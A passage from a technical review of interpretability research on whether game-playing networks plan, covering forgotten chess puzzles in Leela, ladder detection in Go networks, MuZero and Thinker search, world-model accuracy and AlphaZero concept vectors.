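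The opposite happens in some puzzles. In one, Black can force checkmate by taking a piece on f1 with the queen, but the full network prefers two other moves. The table gives the probability of each of the three moves, in per cent.

| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1 (wins) | 45.7 | 60.3 | 88.3 | 30.6 | 5.8 |
| Queen to c8 (loses) | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 37.0 |
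| Queen to d7 (loses) | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 7.4 | 24.7 |

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" when the correct first move is the network's top choice at some earlier layer but not in the final output. They found such puzzles in every Leela network they tried, including smaller ones. For their main set, they used difficult puzzles with a clear reply by the opponent, and required the full network to find all the player's later moves once the correct first move had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

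The example shows a weakness in the definition. The winning capture already ranks first at layer 0, before the network can have calculated much, probably because the early layers rank captures highly in general. In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. A middle layer could therefore rank the right move first even if the network hasn't calculated why it works.

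### Signs of look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

To test for look-ahead, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect. By their criterion, which compares this effect with that of patching a random square, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 usable puzzles. A probe decoded the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Probes on an untrained network also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so part of that gap probably comes from the puzzles themselves.

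To test whether the middle layers needed the look-ahead, Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move still led at layer 13. They removed the single entry in attention head L12H12 that links the third move's landing square to the first's. The correct move lost its lead in 29.9% of the puzzles, and in 44.4% when they also removed the corresponding entry in the head that partly backs up L12H12. Removing the other 4,095 entries in L12H12 together had this effect in 9.8%.

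These are lower bounds, since the information may travel by other paths. Even so, they support a more limited version of the paper's claim that the network "computes the correct tactical solution but does not use it". The claim seems right for a good share of forgotten puzzles, but in the others the correct move may have led partly because it was a capture or a check.

These results show that whatever process finds the solution in solved puzzles also runs in many that the network gets wrong. Like the earlier results, they don't answer p.b. They come from the same kinds of experiment, and a pattern with conditions on future squares could produce all of them.

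### A preference for cautious play

Sandmann and colleagues blame what they call "safety priors". The phrase means a learned preference for safe chess, such as protecting one's king and keeping one's pieces, and has nothing to do with AI safety. They measured it with the scoring rules that an old version of Stockfish used for features such as king safety and threats. For a feature $c$, the preference of layer $\ell$ is the change in $c$ that its move probabilities $\pi_\ell$ would produce on average:

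$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\bigl(c(s_m) - c(s)\bigr)$$

Here $s$ is the current position and $s_m$ is the position after move $m$. Suppose an attacking move lowers the safety of the player's own king by 20 points and a quiet move raises it by 10. A layer that gives the attacking move 70% and the quiet move 30% has a preference of −11, and one that gives them 20% and 80% has a preference of +4.

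Across 10,000 positions from games played by computers, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. From about layer 11 onwards, the preference shifted towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. This shift fits the finding that the network replaces the solution with a quiet move in 68.3% of the forgotten puzzles.

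To test whether the shift causes the errors, the researchers steered the network against it. For each feature, they calculated the direction in the activations that would most increase the full network's preference for it, averaged over ordinary positions, and added or subtracted a multiple of that direction at all 64 squares. The best setting, applied at layer 13, reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats. On 10,000 general puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, gaining 519 puzzles and losing 129. It also recovered 71.7% of the main set of forgotten puzzles, which had not been used to choose the setting. Random directions, tuned the same way, helped much less.

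This is good evidence that caution contributes to the errors, but steering does more than restore solutions found in earlier layers. It also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles in which no layer had ranked the right move first. Puzzle solutions tend to be aggressive, so a network that simply became more likely to choose captures and checks would solve more of them.

Sandmann and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring how closely each feature tracks captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. Features that track them more closely tended to steer better, but three of the four safety features steered better than this relationship predicts. The researchers also steered at layer 2 and tracked the effect through the later layers. About three quarters of the gain for the correct move appeared only in the final layer, which suggests that even early steering works mainly by weakening the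 network's late switch away from that move. How the network implements its preference for safe moves remains unknown.

### What the training asked for

The network learned to imitate the search, so its final output could be wrong about a puzzle and still be what training rewarded, if the search also preferred quiet moves in these positions. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search with its original training settings on every forgotten puzzle. The search gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average and ranked it first in 99.4% of the puzzles. In 77.5% of the puzzles, layer 13 was closer to the search result than the final output was.

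The training objective would therefore have favoured the solution if these positions had come up in training, but they most likely never did. Caution helps in ordinary games, and the network seems to have carried it over to positions where it doesn't. In solved puzzles the last layer usually helps, and layer 13 is closer to the search result than the last layer is in only 7.3% of cases.

The full engine, which adds search to the network, corrects most of the errors. It plays the right move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles after evaluating 8 positions and in 99.1% after 2,048. When the network plays these puzzles without search, a researcher who decoded the winning line from its middle layers would predict the wrong move, and would have even less basis for saying what the network was aiming for.

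### Before the move and after it

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the network's value output rates the position after the correct move as better than the position after the move the network chooses. This seems to directly contradict p.b.'s finding that the value output often doesn't indicate a win even when the network picks the right move.

p.b. evaluated the position before the move, while the 97.0% result comes from comparing positions after it. Sandmann and colleagues measured both, and the averages below are in per cent.

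| Value output | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Before the move: win | 21.6 | 63.0 |
| Before the move: draw | 42.1 | 21.6 |
| Before the move: loss | 36.3 | 15.4 |
| After the correct move: win | 75.6 | 88.6 |

In the puzzle with the capture on f1, the network's estimated chance of winning is 1.4% before the queen captures and 99.8% afterwards. The estimate therefore doesn't reflect the win while the network is choosing its move.

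A low estimate before the move is less strange than it looks, because the value output learns from games the network's own search plays and doesn't measure what perfect play could achieve. For a player who follows policy $\pi$, the value of a position is the average value of the positions its moves lead to:

$$V(s) = \sum_m \pi(m \mid s)\,V(s_m)$$

with $V$ always taken from the side of the player choosing the move. In forgotten puzzles the policy gives the correct move only 16.9% on average, and that move contributes about 12.8 percentage points to the chance of winning. All the moves together give 23.0%, close to the 21.6% that the network estimates directly. So the value output and the policy are consistent with each other, and both miss the win.

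For solved puzzles, the figures partly support Jenner's reply. With filtered puzzles, the network's winning chances average 63.0% when it finds the move and 21.6% when it forgets it, a much wider gap than p.b.'s 40% and 30%. The comparison is rough, because the filtered puzzles come from ordinary games and p.b.'s were composed, but it suggests that the network made many lucky first moves in p.b.'s problems.

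Part of p.b.'s point still holds. A player who had calculated a forced win would be nearly certain of it before moving. The network's win probability averages 63.0% before the correct move and 88.6% after it, even though the move was its first choice. Some of the difference comes from the probability it still gives to worse moves, but averaging over all its moves accounts for only 70.4%. The rest is mostly probability that the network gives to a draw before the move and removes after it.

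## Ladders and trained forecasts in Go networks

In Go, a ladder is an attack that plays out through a long series of forced moves. A single stone far across the board can decide whether it works, even though the moves reach that stone only after dozens of turns. A network that judges ladders correctly must represent the result of those moves in some form, but it doesn't have to represent the moves themselves.

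### A chase across the board

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the points of a grid, usually 19×19. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty.

The table shows a ladder on a 7×7 board. Black stones (●) are already on A2, B1 and C1, and a white stone (○) is on B2. Black plays the odd-numbered moves and White plays the even-numbered ones.

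| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **7** | | | | | | 17 | 19 |
| **6** | | | | | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| **5** | | | | 9 | 12 | 14 | 15 |
| **4** | | | 5 | 8 | 10 | 11 | |
| **3** | | 1 | 4 | 6 | 7 | | |
| **2** | ● | ○ | 2 | 3 | | | |
| **1** | | ● | ● | | | | |

Black's move at B3 leaves the white stone with one liberty, C2. White extends to C2, and the group now has two liberties, C3 and D2. Black takes D2, White has to extend to C3, and the chase continues up the board. White never gets more than two liberties. At the edge, White's move at G6 leaves the group with only one liberty, so Black plays G7 and captures ten stones.

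Now suppose White already has a stone on F6. The first 13 moves can go as before, but White's move at F5 then connects to that stone, and the group has three liberties. Black can't cut these to one in a single move, so White escapes. The stone on F6 is called a ladder breaker. Black is worse off than before the chase, because White threatens moves such as B4, which would leave the black stones on B3 and C4 with one liberty each.

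Whether Black's first move is good therefore depends on a stone that saves White only at move 14. On a full-sized board, reading out a ladder can take about 60 moves, according to *How LZ reads out ladders*, a Go forum post by xela. But a person doesn't need to imagine them all, because every ladder follows the same staircase pattern. A person can usually just look along the diagonal for a white stone in the way, and a network could learn this shortcut too.

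### The breaker signal in Leela Zero

In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Haoxing Du (2023) looked for the mechanism in Leela Zero, an open-source copy of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero. Its network has 40 blocks of two convolutions each, with 256 channels covering the board. Like the chess network, it learned to predict the result of a search, and Du studied it without the search. Many Go programs use separate code to work out ladders, but Leela Zero's network receives only the recent board positions and whose turn it is, so it had to learn to judge ladders itself.

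Du made 50 pairs of boards, each with the start of a ladder and Black to move. The boards in a pair differed only in whether White had a breaker. The network's average log probability for the move that continues the ladder was −0.925 (a probability of 39.7%) without a breaker and −3.375 (3.4%) with one. So the network distinguished the two cases, at least for the simplest kind of breaker, a single stone.

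To find where it did so, Du copied activations from the board with the breaker into the run on the board without it, and measured the effect as

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{no breaker}}}{\ell_{\text{breaker}} - \ell_{\text{no breaker}}}$$

where $\ell$ is the log probability of the ladder move. An effect of 0 means that the copied activations made no difference, and 100% means that they made the network treat the working ladder as a broken one.

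When Du copied only channel 118 in the first five blocks, the effect was 79.9%. Given the averages above, an effect of that size would lower the probability of the ladder move from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7%. Copying channel 118 changes only 1,805 numbers, one for each point of the board in each of the five blocks.

Du also read the network's preferred moves from every block, much as Sandmann and colleagues later did with the chess network. On ordinary positions, the best moves began to stand out by about block 10, but the readouts didn't closely resemble the final output until after block 30. As Sandmann and colleagues point out, Du measured only how far the readouts diverged from that output. The readouts therefore don't show when the network evaluates a ladder. They would probably not have shown the breaker signal anyway, because the blocks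 before the tenth affect the ladder move almost entirely through later blocks.

The timing of the signal fits a signal that runs along the diagonal much better than it fits a calculation that plays out the chase. A convolution carries information at most one point in any direction, including diagonally, and Du found that the network registers the breaker about as soon as information from it can reach the start of the ladder. The ladder needs four moves to advance one point diagonally, so a network that spent one convolution on each move would need about four times as many convolutions as this one uses.

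### What channel 118 leaves out

Channel 118 seems to register that a white stone lies in a certain direction, whether or not there is a ladder for it to break. When Du moved one black stone so that the board no longer contained a ladder, the network's move probabilities changed completely, while the channel stayed nearly the same. This suggests a narrower role for the channel than Du's claim that the network "pretty much records its judgement of the ladder in a single feature". Later blocks must combine the channel with the shape of the stones to evaluate the move, and Du did not find out how they detect a ladder.

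It is also unclear how the network computes channel 118. Du identified 154 combinations of block and channel that help form it, but together they reproduced only about 40% of its effect. Du judged that tracing the whole mechanism, from input to final move, would take too much computation and produce a map too large to be meaningful.

The network also has no general ladder procedure that works in every direction. Ladders can run towards any of the four corners, and the network seems to have a separate breaker signal for each. Its evaluation was much worse when the ladder was already longer or shorter than the two starting lengths Du used. Du thinks it does worse on longer ladders because players almost never play ladders out, so the training games contain few long ones. A network that worked through the moves should find a longer ladder easier, since fewer moves remain.

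Wu, who wrote the Go program KataGo, made a similar point in a comment on Du's post. Leela Zero sometimes fails to detect that a large group has only one liberty left. Wu took this as a sign that such networks count liberties using layers of rules of thumb that almost always work, rather than a correct general algorithm.

### Commentators' concepts

A year before Du's study, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, trained probes to find out which Go concepts two networks represent. They labelled positions from 9,524 games that volunteer reviewers, some of them professionals, had commented on move by move. For four patterns (cuts, eyes, ladders and walls), they wrote rules that check the board. For vaguer concepts, they recorded whether the reviewer's comment contained any of 30 common Go terms, and they added 60 ordinary words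 as a control.

One network had learned by imitating the moves in 228,000 games and played at a good amateur level. The other, ELF OpenGo, had learned by reinforcement learning and was far stronger. Tomlin and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each label on each layer and on the raw board. They evaluated the probes by the area under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 0.5. This area is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random example with the label than to a random example without it.

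| Label | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|
| Four board patterns, average | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 30 Go terms in comments, average | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| "Pincer" (attack on a corner approach) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| "Ko" (repetitive capture sequence) | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| "Reading" (calculating an upcoming sequence) | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The patterns were easiest to decode from early layers and the terms from later ones. Tomlin and colleagues conclude that the later layers contain abstractions like those people use to talk about the game. The Go terms were clearly more predictable than the ordinary words, but some may be predictable just from simple features of the board. For example, "fuseki" (the opening) scored about 0.85, but reviewers mostly use it when there are few stones on the board. The lower scores for the terms partly reflect noise, since reviewers often don't mention what both players can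 see.

A label like "reading" is limited evidence of planning. Its score means that a probe can predict, somewhat better than chance, when a reviewer is likely to mention calculation. It doesn't show that the network is calculating, and the much weaker network scored slightly higher.

Ladders were by far the hardest of the four patterns to decode from both networks. They were easier to decode from ELF OpenGo than from the imitation network, which often misplayed them. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that ELF OpenGo often mishandled ladders too. The difference in decoding is a little surprising, because the imitation network's input includes the number of liberties of each group, and the ladder label depends on liberties. But the networks differ in design, training and strength, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

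The ladder label also doesn't indicate who wins. Tomlin and colleagues marked a point if it was the last liberty of a player's own group and playing there would give the group exactly two liberties. In the 7×7 example, C2 gets the label after Black's first move, with or without the white ladder breaker on F6. A simple rule can compute the label from the current board, so it depends on at most one future move. Du's channel 118 picks out the breaker regardless of the ladder. To judge Black's first move, a network has to combine information about the ladder and the breaker.

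Tomlin and colleagues didn't change any activations, so they can't show whether either network uses these concepts. Little Go probing work has appeared since 2025, apart from a study by Yang, Meng and Wen (2026). They trained a small language-model-style network on problems about whether a group can survive, decoded liberties, eyes and group status from its activations, and changed those activations to test the effect on its moves. *TsuGO*, also from 2026, uses similar problems to study how language models organise their search, but it examines their written reasoning rather than their activations.

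### Forecasts that KataGo learns on purpose

KataGo is a strong open-source Go program that learns by playing itself. Its network is trained to predict the opponent's next move, the final score and which player will own each point at the end of the game, as well as good moves and the winner (Wu, 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). Researchers therefore wouldn't need a probe to find these forecasts.

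For ownership, training minimises

$$-w \sum_{l}\sum_{p} o(l,p)\,\log \hat{o}(l,p)$$

where $o(l,p)$ is 1 if player $p$ ends up owning point $l$, 0 if the other player does and 0.5 if they share it. The network's forecast is $\hat{o}(l,p)$, and $w$ sets how much ownership counts in training. If Black ends up owning a point, a forecast of 0.9 for Black adds 0.105 to the sum and a forecast of 0.1 adds 2.303.

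Wu included these forecasts because they speed up learning. After a loss, the error in the ownership forecast points to the part of the board that the network evaluated wrongly, which the result alone can't do. In shorter training runs, reaching the same strength took about 1.65 times as long without the ownership and score forecasts, and about 1.3 times as long without the forecast of the opponent's reply.

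The ownership output is very close to a linear probe. For each point, it takes a weighted sum of the network's final activations there and squashes the result to between −1 and 1. Unlike a probe, it trains together with the network, which learns activations that make the forecast easy to read. Decoding ownership from those activations would therefore mostly confirm that training had worked, and would not be evidence that the network had learned to plan by itself. Other researchers use the forecasts as ordinary data. For example, *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses KataGo's ownership maps to measure how groups of stones affect one another.

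KataGo's input also marks stones that a ladder can capture and moves that would catch the opponent in a ladder. A probe that decoded the result of a ladder from KataGo could just be recovering this information from the input.

The program doesn't use the ownership and reply forecasts to choose its moves, as *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) also notes. But the part of the network that chooses moves uses the same activations as the forecasts, so the information may still affect play. Only an intervention on those activations could show whether it does.

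Networks can also learn such forecasts without being trained to make them. In the comments on Du's post, Wu described an earlier network trained only to predict the next move in human games. One of its internal maps looked to Wu like a forecast of who would own which part of the board. Wu judged this by eye, but it suggests that the significance of a decoded map depends more on the network's training objective than on the map's label. A decoded ownership map would be more interesting in the earlier network than in KataGo, where it would be routine because KataGo is trained to predict ownership.

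### Knowing the result without the moves

Even an ownership forecast that emerged by itself would not be a plan, because it encodes an outcome and not the moves that lead to it. If KataGo forecasts that Black will own B2, the forecast implies that the white stone there is lost, but not whether Black captures it in a ladder or in some other way, or the order of the moves. The box routes in the Sokoban network do specify a sequence of moves, and the decoded third move in the chess network does so in part. Neither Du nor Tomlin and colleagues found an encoded sequence of moves in a Go network.

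Ladders are also a poor place to look for a plan. Every ladder follows the same staircase, so even if a probe could predict from the starting position that Black's fifth move would be at D5, a simple rule could predict the same thing from the first few stones. Changing the activations at D5 wouldn't help much either. If the network then rejected the ladder, it might have followed the moves as far as D5 or only detected an obstacle on the diagonal.

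The labels are also a problem. In Sokoban, researchers take them from what the agent goes on to do. But Go players rarely play out a ladder, because both can usually see who would win it. If Black's ladder works, White normally gives up the stone and plays elsewhere, so most of the 19 moves in the example never happen. A probe trained on the moves actually played would learn almost nothing about the ladder, even if the network had computed every step.

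## Agents that search with an explicit world model

Unlike a Go network, which can judge a ladder without representing its moves, MuZero and Thinker generate possible futures one move at a time in a learned world model. A researcher can therefore read the moves directly from the search, without a probe, but it is harder to find out what the model represents as the result of those moves.

### How MuZero chooses a move

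MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, has three learned functions:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

MuZero's function $h$ turns the observations so far into a hidden state, which is a list of activations. The function $g$ takes a hidden state and an imagined action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The function $f$ computes a policy and a value estimate from any hidden state. To consider "up, then left", MuZero applies $g$ twice, without producing a picture of the board at either step.

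Monte Carlo tree search, the procedure in the full Leela engine, decides which actions to imagine. At each hidden state it follows the action with the highest score:

$$Q(a) + c\,p(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average value found so far after action $a$, $p(a)$ is the probability the policy gives it, $N(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $N$ is the total number of tries for all actions, and $c$ is about 1.25. Suppose the search has tried "left" 15 times with an average value of 0.6 and "right" once with a value of 0.5. If the policy gives each a probability of 0.5, the scores are about 0.76 for "left" and 1.75 for "right", so the search tries "right" next. If the policy instead gives "left" 0.95 and "right" 0.05, the scores are about 0.90 and 0.63, so the search tries "left" again. The policy therefore strongly influences which futures MuZero explores.

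After a fixed number of these simulations (800 per move in board games and 50 in Atari games), MuZero favours the action the search has tried most. Researchers had to steer the Sokoban network to show that its decoded route affected its moves, but MuZero's search affects its moves by design. This direct link holds only for the first move of the favoured line, because MuZero searches again after every real move and may then favour a different line.

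### How Thinker learns to search

*Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) replaced the hand-written search with one that the agent learns. Before each real action, the agent takes 19 imaginary steps. At each step, it chooses an action to try in the world model and decides whether to return to the current position. It must return once it is five moves deep. It then takes the twentieth action in the real game.

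The number of imaginary steps is fixed, so the agent doesn't choose when to consult the model or for how long. It learns which sequences of actions to try, when to abandon one and how to use the results, and it can also learn to ignore them. The program gives it a short summary of the search, including the average and best predicted returns for each action. Imaginary steps earn no reward, so training encourages them only as far as they improve the agent's real moves.

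After 50 million game steps, Thinker solved about 95% of Sokoban levels, while the same learning algorithm without the world model solved 56.7%. Its search also differs from MuZero's. For example, it learned to abandon a line of play when it reached a position it could not undo. In one level that Chung and colleagues illustrate, the agent imagined four lines that pushed different boxes towards targets, then followed the third for its next five real moves.

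### Predicting five moves in a row

If an agent usually follows such lines, they should help an observer predict what it will do. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) tested this on four kinds of Sokoban agent, each trained for 25 million steps. The four were MuZero, Thinker, a DRC (the recurrent design from the earlier Sokoban studies) and IMPALA, a model-free agent that the paper classed as non-planning.

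For each agent they trained a network to predict the next five actions. One version received only the current board and the action the agent was about to take. The other also received part of the agent's inner state:

| Agent | Inner state given to the predictor |
|---|---|
| MuZero | the most visited line in the search |
| Thinker | all the imagined lines and the summaries of the search |
| DRC | the hidden states at every tick |
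| IMPALA | the output of the last convolutional layer |

A prediction counted as correct only if all five actions were right. With 50,000 training examples, using the inner state raised MuZero's score from 40% to 87%. Thinker improved by a similar amount, while the DRC and IMPALA improved moderately.

MuZero's gain shows that its repeated searches mostly agree. If each new search had often changed the result of the previous one, the most visited line would have predicted the fifth move poorly.

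The DRC's smaller gain doesn't mean that it has less of a plan. The test required predicting a list of timed actions, which Bush and colleagues could barely decode even from a DRC whose route they could read. The predictor, a convolutional network followed by a three-layer transformer, was also powerful enough to compute some of the future itself. Chung and colleagues accept that the hidden states may help simply because they are easier to learn from than the raw board. IMPALA's gain makes this explanation hard to dismiss, so IMPALA is a useful control for probe studies.

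### A square that doesn't matter to the agent

Chung and colleagues also painted a random empty square blue, which had no effect on the game or the reward, and tried to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. The imagined lines of play from MuZero and Thinker greatly improved these predictions, but the inner states of the DRC and IMPALA did not.

The researchers suggest that the DRC and IMPALA ignore the blue square because it earns no reward. Consistent with this, adding the outputs of earlier layers slightly improved the prediction for IMPALA. But this can't be the whole explanation for the DRC, because the predictor's input included the current board, with the blue square on it. The only other information it needed was whether the agent's route crossed that square. The predictor had to learn to match the square to the route from one yes-or-no label per board, while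 the route probes of Bush and colleagues had a label for every square. The DRC's inner state may therefore have held the answer in a form that the predictor failed to learn. This DRC had also trained for only a tenth as long as the one Bush and colleagues used.

### Running the agent in a simulator

An observer can also predict an agent's moves by letting it play in a learned copy of the game. Chung and colleagues ran the DRC and IMPALA for five steps each in a separately trained world model and gave the results to the predictor. Its predictions were better than those made from the inner states of MuZero and Thinker. The method worked for IMPALA as well as for the DRC, so accurate prediction of an agent's future does not show whether the agent plans.

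The world model was almost perfect, so the researchers made it worse in three ways. They shrank it, had the game ignore a random quarter of the agent's actions, or displayed the character up to one step from its true position. The small model sometimes predicted that a box would move through a wall, and when the game ignored actions, the character gradually faded from the predicted boards.

The accuracy of action predictions generally fell less for MuZero and Thinker than for the simulated DRC and IMPALA. This is probably because a planner with a faulty model still acts on the plan it made with that model, so the plan still predicts its actions well. A simulated agent that sees an impossible board, however, may do something it would never do in the real game. For visits to the blue square, neither method was consistently better. This comparison is less reliable than the main result because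 the predictions started at different levels of accuracy and Chung and colleagues trained only one agent of each kind per setting.

### Why the hidden states need not look like boards

For this comparison, Chung and colleagues modified MuZero by giving it Thinker's world model, which predicts the board itself, and adding a training penalty for getting any feature of the board wrong. This is why its imagined lines could include the blue square. The 87% therefore shows what an observer can learn from a search through recognisable boards, but it does not show whether the original MuZero's hidden states contain such boards.

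The original training scores the network only on how accurately it predicts the reward, the value and the policy. For example, two Sokoban boards might differ only in where the blue square is. Every sequence of moves earns the same reward on both, so the same predictions are correct for both, and the network can give them the same hidden state. Schrittwieser and colleagues intended this, so that the model doesn't have to predict irrelevant detail.

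A probe trained on real boards could fail on imagined ones, even if the information is in the hidden state. The network can reach a hidden state by imagining three moves or by seeing the real board after those moves. Training requires both hidden states to give the right predictions, but it doesn't require them to match.

Hidden states can still contain recognisable boards in games where the details of the board matter. In Go, almost any stone can affect who wins, so a model that predicts values and good moves well must encode much of the board. Predicting boards also seems to help in Sokoban. In their work on Thinker, Chung and colleagues found that a MuZero-style model without board prediction performed worse.

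### How quickly the imagined boards go wrong

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero together with a decoder that turns hidden states back into observations. The decoder's errors also shaped the hidden states, so the results show what MuZero's model can represent when it is trained to reconstruct observations, but not what it would represent without that training. Adding the decoder changed playing strength little overall.

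In 9×9 Go and in Gomoku, where the aim is to get five stones in a row, the decoded boards stayed clear for a few imagined moves and were blurred by the twentieth. In three Atari games, the decoded images became inaccurate sooner, especially for small moving objects such as the ball, even though training in those games also pushed the imagined states to match the observed ones. Training runs the model for only five imagined steps at a time.

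The researchers also decoded a whole search tree in Gomoku. Some branches included moves onto occupied points or continued after the game was over, and the boards decoded from these branches were blurred. In one branch, White completed a row of five after Black had already won, yet the value estimate still favoured Black. Value estimates stayed accurate for about ten steps beyond the end of a game. A hidden state can therefore give a useful value without corresponding to any legal board.

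This helps explain why MuZero plays well with an inaccurate model. The search also averages many value estimates, and in Go the averages were much more accurate than single estimates, probably because errors in opposite directions cancel. Larger searches kept helping in Go and Gomoku, but in Breakout and Ms. Pacman performance fell when the search grew to thousands of simulations.

### Accuracy away from the agent's own policy

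He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured the model by its predicted rewards, which avoids the need for a decoder. For a sequence of $h$ actions, the error is

$$\left|\ \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} \;-\; \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat r_{t+k}\ \right|$$

where $r$ is the real reward and $\hat r$ the predicted one. They trained 20 to 30 agents on each of three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing Breakout. When they evaluated the agent's own policy, the error was close to zero for short sequences and grew steadily up to the limit of five or ten steps. When they tried every possible sequence of four or eight actions, the error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose.

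They then removed the policy's influence on the search, so that it initially treated all actions as equally promising, and replaced the value estimates with random play inside the model. The search failed completely in two of the three tasks and worked only partly in the pole task. With the policy's guidance, the search stayed closer to familiar actions, where the model was more accurate.

The line MuZero favours is thus likely to be the most accurate part of its search. A researcher who reads a rejected line can't tell whether it leads to a bad outcome or the model mispredicts it. How much this matters depends on the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that in Go, MuZero's search did as well as one with a perfect model, even when given about a hundred times the search time used in training.

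### Dreamer and other agents that learn from imagined play

*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains that Dreamer learns to reconstruct its observations from its hidden states. This makes its imagined futures easy to inspect, but Dreamer imagines them to train its policy. When it plays, the policy picks each action without a search, so a future decoded from the world model is not a plan for the current move.

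A world model's predictions are also not always accurate. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) froze the world models of five agents, including DreamerV3, and let an outside controller play in them. Balls vanished or reversed direction in mid-air. The images had looked consistent when the agents' own policies were playing, which fits the finding that MuZero's model is most accurate for policies close to its own.

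Lu and colleagues also trained new policies entirely inside the frozen models and tested them in the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21. DreamerV3's original policy averaged −5.5 and the new one −20.9. For an agent called STORM, the score fell from 18.7 to −21. They did only one training run per agent, but all four agents' new policies did worse than the originals in most of the 26 Atari games.

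Probes that read the current state of a game can miss such failures, because a model can represent that state well and still predict badly what comes next. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) used probes of this kind on IRIS and DIAMOND, two world models that predict game images. In Breakout, linear probes on the models accounted for up to 85% of the variation in the ball's horizontal position, which linear probes on raw pixels could not predict at all. The paddle's position could be decoded almost perfectly from both the models and raw pixels.

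*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) showed that probes can score perfectly on a model that predicts badly. Its test model received the exact state of a cart and pole but made noisy predictions from it, and probes scored perfectly however bad the predictions became. The paper then tested real models by comparing each imagined hidden state with the one the model computed from what actually happened. For TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with its model, the match on the cart and pole after ten steps was 97.4% when it received the exact state and 29.6% when it received images, although it could do the task either way. Performance dropped sharply when the agent planned with the image-based model alone, without its learned reward, value and policy predictions, which had been making up for the poor model.

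*Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* similarly warns about comparing models by their probe scores. In that 2026 study, four models for a block-pushing task had success rates from 49.3% to 92.7%, but their linear probe scores differed by less than 0.03 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

### Directions that separate good lines from bad ones

AlphaZero avoids the problem of unrecognisable futures, because it searches with the real rules and every position in its tree is a real board. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, used its chess searches to look for ideas behind its plans. They compared the line the search chose with a worse line it had also explored, and looked for a vector $v$ that solves

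$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \ge v\cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every } t \le T$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the network's activations at step $t$ of the better and worse lines. Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the weights' absolute values, makes most of the weights zero. A vector of all zeros satisfies the condition as written, so a working version must also require a gap between the two sides. If AlphaZero chose the line to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality reverses. Unlike an ordinary probe, this method needs no human label for the idea.

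One of the layers the researchers used has 16,384 activations, so it is easy to find a vector that separates a few lines of play but means nothing elsewhere. To filter out such vectors, they picked other positions that fitted each vector, trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on some of them and checked whether it then chose better moves in the rest. This test removed 97.6% of the vectors. They also discarded 27.1% of the remaining vectors because activations from human games could represent them about as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games.

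Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the surviving vectors, studied AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles, and tried new ones. Their scores rose from 0 to 42%, 33 to 58%, 25 to 42% and 38 to 44%. Each had only 12 to 16 puzzles per stage, so the last improvement was a single puzzle. No comparison group studied unrelated puzzles, so the gains may also come from getting used to AlphaZero's style.

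These vectors represent something the better lines share, such as gaining space while restricting the opponent's pieces. They don't specify the moves, which the researchers already had from the search tree. When Schut and colleagues added vectors to AlphaZero's activations, it solved more puzzles on the matching theme. But those vectors came from strategic themes that people had labelled, so it remains unclear whether the newly discovered ones influence AlphaZero's choice of move.

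## A language model finding its way through a grid

Unlike the Sokoban, chess and Go networks, which learned from games, GPT-OSS-20B learned from text. It is a small language model that OpenAI released in 2025, and it can act as an agent when a program describes a maze to it and carries out the moves it names. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained probes on this agent to decode both the place it should reach and the moves it would make on the way.

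### A maze made of text

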